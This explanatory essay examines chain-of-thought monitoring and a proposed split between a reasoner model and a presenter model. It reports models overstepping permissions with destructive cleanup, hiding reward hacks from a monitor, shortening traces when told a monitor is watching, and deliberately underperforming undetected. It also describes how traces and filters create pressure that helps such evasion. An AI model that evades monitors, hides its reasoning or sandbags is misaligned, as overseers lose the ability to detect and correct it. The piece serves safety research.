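Anthropic tested how well its training monitor holds up against deliberate evasion. Researchers had Mythos Preview rewrite records of reward hacks that the monitor reliably caught, to make the hacks less noticeable. After one attempt, the monitor still rated every hack as severe. When Mythos Preview could make up to 50 edits and see the monitor's reasoning between rounds, about 40% of the hacks were no longer rated severe. Anthropic considers the second test unrealistically hard because the company doesn't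 train against the monitor. Developers who fix environments aren't trying to evade the monitor either, but the result shows why they shouldn't keep adjusting a run until the warnings stop.

Anthropic says it acts on what its monitors find, but tries to limit the damage by keeping the monitoring, the evaluations used to develop fixes, and the training data separate. When monitoring, an audit or real use reveals a problem, staff build a simple evaluation that recreates it and develop fixes against that evaluation. The training data for the fix comes from a third source. Staff don't train or repeatedly adjust the model against the original monitoring, so it can serve as an independent check.

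During early internal use of Mythos Preview, Anthropic saw the model exceed its permissions and carry out destructive cleanup, and added training environments that penalised such behaviour. The environments rewarded the model only for avoiding the behaviour, not for completing the task. A reward for completion could have taught it to do the same things covertly.

### What a new reasoner inherits

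Developers often begin training a new model by having it imitate records from an older one, a step called supervised fine-tuning. Redwood's reviewer notes that OpenAI sometimes trains models on the outputs of previous models, and worries that new models may inherit traces that are hard to monitor. The reviewer considers it very plausible that either this inheritance or spillover from rewarded answers matters more than the small amount of accidental grading.

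Filtering the records can add pressure of its own. Let $k(z)$ be 1 if a filter keeps a trace and 0 if it discards it. Training the reasoner to imitate the traces that remain moves its weights in the direction

$$\mathbb{E}_{z\sim\pi_{\text{old}}}\big[k(z)\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(z\mid x)\big]$$

up to a constant. This has the same form as the reasoner's policy gradient, with the filter's decision in place of the reward. A filter that reads traces is therefore a form of trace reward, even in a stage of training that has no grader. Anthropic names this as one of the two exceptions to its rule against training on traces. It filtered some of Mythos Preview's fine-tuning data, based on older models' transcripts, with access to the reasoning.

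Suppose an older model took a shortcut in 100 of 1,000 transcripts and admitted it in 20 of the traces. A filter that removes the transcripts with admissions leaves 80 shortcuts in 980 transcripts, so the rate of shortcuts falls only from 10% to about 8%, and the new reasoner's training data contains no admitted shortcuts. Filtering with hidden tests that catch 70% of the shortcuts, whether or not the trace mentions them, would leave about 30 shortcuts, 6 of them admitted. This removes more of the bad behaviour and keeps the share of shortcuts that are admitted at one in five.

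Separate weights don't help if the new reasoner learns from an older single model, whose traces may already show the effects of both kinds of spillover. Training it on a presenter's replies would be worse, because it would learn to reason in the style of a finished answer. A split does let the developer keep separate data for each model and train only the presenter on replies. A commenter on the review suggested that imitating even a good model's traces could teach a new model that its reasoning should look nice. They guessed that this matters little if the imitation comes before reinforcement learning. They also noted that a model with no examples of traces might fall back on the style of ordinary answers, which isn't much better.

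A developer can also label every stored transcript with the model that produced it, then exclude transcripts produced by models whose traces a grader had read. This works only for faults someone has found. OpenAI found its own faults by scanning old runs, and Redwood's reviewer expects other effects on earlier models' traces to be very hard to find later.

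## What the split protects and what it costs

If a developer manages to close all of these routes, the reasoner writes frankly, but the presenter still trains on presentation reward and may well mislead the user about what the reasoner did. Kokotajlo, Demski and others disagreed about whether such a system is worth building.

### The case for a detector that sometimes works

The argument for the design is modest. Someone in the original discussion asked why the reasoner would plot openly and leave the concealing to the presenter, rather than divide the work some other way. Demski answered that OpenAI's report on o1 already showed this pattern, and that the exact division mattered little as long as an honest trace accompanied a dishonest answer. He accepted that this mismatch wouldn't always appear, but thought a lie detector that works some of the time was better than none. He compared the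 trace to a child's diary. A parent who reads it without giving the child reason to suspect snooping might learn about some lies, or might learn nothing.

Anthropic has since seen this kind of mismatch in a single model. It gave Claude Mythos Preview a record of work in which small acts had already compromised research, and checked whether the model would continue them. According to a reader's summary, *excerpts and notes on mythos model card*, the later of two versions continued in 7% of cases, compared with 3% for Opus 4.6. When Mythos Preview continued, its output was much more likely to misrepresent its reasoning. A monitor can catch this only while the reasoning openly shows what the model is doing, and the split is meant to keep it that way.

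### Why Demski doubted it for deployment

Demski's first objection was that the two models together are still a system trained to mislead, since training can favour thoughts that help a deceptive presenter. He imagined a developer who trains the pair, discards the presenter and then gives the reasoner alignment training. By then the reasoner has practised thinking about how to deceive, and the alignment training might remove some of that skill and hide the rest.

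This objection is strongest when the reasoner trains on the full reward. Under a split reward, the reasoner gets no reward for helping the presenter mislead someone unless doing so also raises the task score. That could still happen if the task grader is a language model that accepts the reply's claims as true.

Demski also thought deception was hard to remove once a model had learned it, so developers should keep well away from it throughout training. Models already help build their successors by writing code and supplying training feedback, and he worried that this could let a small tendency to deceive grow. Another participant thought Kokotajlo expected training to produce at least some censoring or mild deception in the presenter, and that o1 already showed a bit of this. Demski concluded that they disagreed about how much deception was a problem.

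Demski also questioned what anyone would do with the evidence. A developer that has promised not to train on the trace can discard a deceptive model or make excuses for it. He thought excuses were more realistic, because companies have strong financial reasons to do little. Users can't check the trace if the company hides it. With very low confidence, he favoured discouraging developers from leaving the trace out of safety training.

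Demski understood one variant of the proposal as deliberately training the model to deceive, and compared it to rigging a coin to land on heads and then checking whether it had. The variant's proposer replied that only the presenter would be trained, as a separate model, so the reasoner could still give a warning. Demski agreed that he had overlooked this distinction.

One participant replied to the objection about evidence that a developer can still read the trace to check for serious problems. That seems right, because a developer can stop a model, refuse to release it or repair a training task without rewarding or penalising the model's reasoning. *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (Davies and Bearman, 2026) gives a recent example. OpenAI has said that its trace monitoring would probably have caught the agents that hacked the AI company Hugging Face, had it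 been running.

Demski suggested keeping only honest examples and using them to train a new system from the same base model. But if the filter depends on the reasoning traces, it puts pressure on the new system's reasoning.

None of this addresses his worry about incentives. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026 while acknowledging that it was harder to monitor than earlier models. Davies and Bearman conclude that reputational pressure may not be enough to keep models monitorable.

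### Whether a weak presenter can scheme alone

Supporters of the split hoped that a weak presenter could scheme only through the trace, where a monitor could see it. One participant added that if the presenter could scheme without a trace, the reasoner could too. The split would then be no worse than a single model.

Demski replied that a clever reasoner and a weak presenter can still together amount to a clever schemer. If a developer uses the pair to supervise or train later models, the danger is much the same as with one deceptive model.

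A weak presenter probably limits what can go wrong after the trace ends, but it can still leave out a warning or soften an admission, since neither takes much planning. A commenter on the July 2025 note by lukemarks and colleagues suggested another benefit. If a stronger model were trained to help a weaker, frozen one earn reward, the weaker one might understand a proposed cheat and refuse to carry it out. Nobody in the discussion tested this, and it would only work if the weaker model could recognise the cheat.

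### Memory, computing and time

Replying to Kokotajlo in the same discussion, the researchers described the drawbacks of running two models. The developer has to keep both sets of weights in memory. The presenter also has to process all the text so far when it takes over, because it can't reuse the reasoner's key-value cache. A language model normally stores intermediate results in this cache so that it doesn't have to process the whole text again for every new word.

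Splitting the reasoning and the answer between two models of the same size at most doubles the computing. The simplest arrangement reaches that limit because both models process every token, and the system keeps the output of whichever model should be writing. The researchers expected a sensible design to need less.

As an invented example, take a prompt of 3,000 tokens, a trace of 2,000 and a reply of 300. Assume that the cost of processing a token is proportional to the size of the model:

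| Arrangement | Computing, in tokens processed by the large model | Compared with one model |
|---|---|---|
| One large model | 5,300 | 1.00 |
| Large presenter that reads the whole trace | 10,300 | 1.94 |
| Large presenter that reads a 300-token message instead | 8,600 | 1.62 |
| Presenter a tenth of the size that reads the whole trace | 5,530 | 1.04 |

The size of the presenter matters most here. The researchers also suggested a smaller presenter, since its job is easier.

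The researchers' paired runs in the terminal task took 30% longer for the same number of episodes, using two models of the same size and no optimisation. This figure measures the increase in time rather than computation, which could at most double. The delay may have been modest because a model can read existing text much faster than it can write new text. The researchers had not yet tried larger models, and a commercial service handling many users at once could have quite different bottlenecks.

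### Summarisers that developers already run

Kokotajlo wrote that he used to expect companies to reject the split as too expensive, even if it worked. He became more optimistic because companies were already showing users summaries of the reasoning. If they were passing the raw trace to a separate model to write these summaries, he thought they might also have a separate model write the answer.

Adding a presenter changes training much more than adding a summariser does. A summariser only restates the reasoning for display. The reasoning model still writes the answer, so both kinds of spillover can continue. Adding a presenter means having separate weights write the answer and deciding which rewards each model receives.

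The split also requires the presenter to be more reliable than a model that only summarizes reasoning. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that up to 80% of the reasoning summaries were missing when the UK's AI Security Institute tested Astra on long simulated cyber tasks. The institute warned that such gaps could undermine monitoring by outsiders who see only summaries. If a presenter failed at that rate, users would often get no answer.

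No leading developer appears to have said that it uses a full split. OpenAI describes its reasoning models, including Astra, as producing a long chain of thought before responding.

### What developers reported about monitorability in 2026

The value of protecting a trace depends on how much the model writes in it. In 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind all disclosed signs that their newest models were becoming harder to monitor.

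OpenAI gives the most detailed account. On tests where nobody encouraged the model to hide anything, Astra's traces were less informative than those of its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Most of the gap came from shorter traces that omitted or weakened the evidence a monitor needed, and Astra also produced more traces that were empty or nearly empty. The gap largely closed on three tests when OpenAI compared longer traces of similar length. It remained on two others because changing the prompt shifted Astra's answers, while the reasons in its traces seemed unrelated to the change.

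Astra also has far more control over what it writes in its reasoning traces. Earlier in 2026, OpenAI had judged that such control was unlikely to be a major risk yet. Among traces of 750 to 1,250 tokens, Astra followed instructions about their form or content 60.9% of the time, compared with 16.1% for Sol and 1.7% for GPT-5.5 Thinking. In one example, OpenAI asked a trivia question and told Astra to think about anything else. Astra described sunlight on a wooden desk in its trace and still answered correctly.

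In another test, OpenAI told Astra to attack a decoy server. When the prompt didn't mention monitoring, a monitor that read only the trace caught every successful attack. When OpenAI told Astra that such a monitor was present, without asking it to evade the monitor, Astra wrote much shorter traces and the monitor caught substantially fewer attacks. Some successful attacks had no trace at all. A monitor that could also see the model's actions caught all of them.

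Actions reveal less when misbehaviour looks like an honest mistake. OpenAI told Astra to underperform on multiple-choice questions about dangerous knowledge and to avoid detection. The trace monitor caught fewer than 11% of Astra's deliberate errors and nearly 100% of Sol's. The first layer of OpenAI's production monitor, which read the full record, caught almost none from either model. The underperformance in these tests was instructed, and OpenAI also found Astra less likely than Sol to violate safety and security restrictions.

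Astra's control over its trace increased during reinforcement learning, and the increase correlated with its ability to work without one. OpenAI says it is fairly confident that it did no significant direct grading of the trace, so a repeat of the earlier grading accidents is an unlikely explanation. Spillover from rewards on the answer could still have contributed, and training a split version would help test that. But Astra's reduced need to write things down suggests a cause that a split would not remove. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) calls for ways to audit alignment beyond reading the trace.

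Anthropic reported a smaller change. Claude Mythos 5.1, released in September, is one of two configurations of the same model that differ in their safeguards (Anthropic, *System Card*, 2026). Davies and Bearman quote Anthropic's finding that Mythos 5.1 had "slightly increased" control over its trace compared with Mythos Preview with the most effective prompt. They also report that Anthropic's automated audits still find reasoning that doesn't match behaviour, though its more powerful models have been improving on this measure.

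Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), as quoted by Davies and Bearman, describes monitoring Argon as "more challenging compared to past models". Google DeepMind also found Argon's traces legible, informative and free of spontaneous obfuscation, and assessed Argon's control over its trace as no higher than Gemini 3.1 Pro's for traces of the same length. That is only mildly reassuring if Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, is right that Gemini 3.1 Pro has more such control than any current model. In *Gemini 4 Argon*, thezvi writes that Argon can often defeat trace monitoring when motivated to, but that doing so makes it perform worse on hard tasks.

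In an excerpt of its report that Cheng posted, Google also describes a small experimental run that put direct pressure on the model's thoughts, which is what the split is meant to avoid. The share of reward hacks that went unmentioned in the trace rose from 11.2% at the start to 36.4% by the end. In a comparable run after Google had stopped showing the grader the thoughts, mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant. Keeping traces away from graders therefore still seems worthwhile, even though it can't make a model write down what it doesn't need to.

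The three companies' results can't show which model is hardest to monitor. Davies and Bearman point out that the companies use different tests and measures, and run most of them privately. They recommend an audit by outsiders with deeper access.

### Reasoning that never reaches the page

A model does some of its computation internally, before it writes each token. The UK institute measured how much Astra could compute internally by giving it competition mathematics problems and requiring an immediate answer. Astra reached 50% reliability on problems that would take a person about 30.9 minutes, compared with 3.6 minutes for Sol. The institute cautions that Astra may have seen some of the problems in training, which would inflate its result.

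Media reports have suggested that Astra uses a looped transformer, which could do more reasoning internally before writing anything. Davies and Bearman note that OpenAI has not categorically confirmed this. OpenAI says it is quite confident that changes in architecture don't explain the increase in Astra's control over its trace.

Separate weights can't expose this internal reasoning, because they only change which rewards update the model that writes the trace. Suppose a reasoner succeeds at a task with probability $s_1$ if it writes out its working and $s_0$ if it writes only a conclusion. Training also charges a small cost $c$ for the extra length. If the reasoner writes out its working with probability $p$, the gradient on the logit for doing so is

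$$p(1-p)\,(s_1-s_0-c)$$

Take $p=0.5$ and $c=0.02$. On a task where writing raises success from 10% to 90%, the gradient is $0.25\times0.78=0.195$, so training strongly favours written reasoning. If the model later succeeds 90% of the time with or without writing, the gradient becomes $0.25\times(-0.02)=-0.005$, and training slowly removes the written reasoning. Splitting the reward doesn't change either gradient, because neither includes a presentation reward.

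One benefit of the split is that the reasoner has to write down any conclusion it passes on, because the presenter receives only text. In a single model, the answer can draw on internal results from earlier in the text, including results the model never put into words. Even with the split, the reasoner can leave out why it reached a conclusion.

In October 2026, Bürger and colleagues argued that monitoring can fail even when a model needs its reasoning trace to reach the answer. They expect monitoring to become reliable only when the model must spend enough consecutive steps on the specific thing the monitor is meant to detect.

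Some of OpenAI's results suggest that long reasoning is still hard to hide. OpenAI asked Astra to secretly solve difficult mathematics problems during programming work and put the answers into its code. The problems took Astra between 1,000 and 32,000 tokens to solve. Astra could solve some of them, but a monitor that read the trace and actions always detected the attempt. A protected trace is therefore probably most useful against misbehaviour that takes extended written reasoning, and much less useful against a shortcut that the model can choose at once.

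A developer can estimate how much of a particular risk falls into each group before paying for a second model. The developer can give the reasoner tasks with known opportunities to cheat, then compare how it behaves when it can write freely and when it must act immediately. If the reasoner submits the narrow invoice patch equally often in both cases, the developer will have to rely mainly on hidden tests and a monitor that reads the code.
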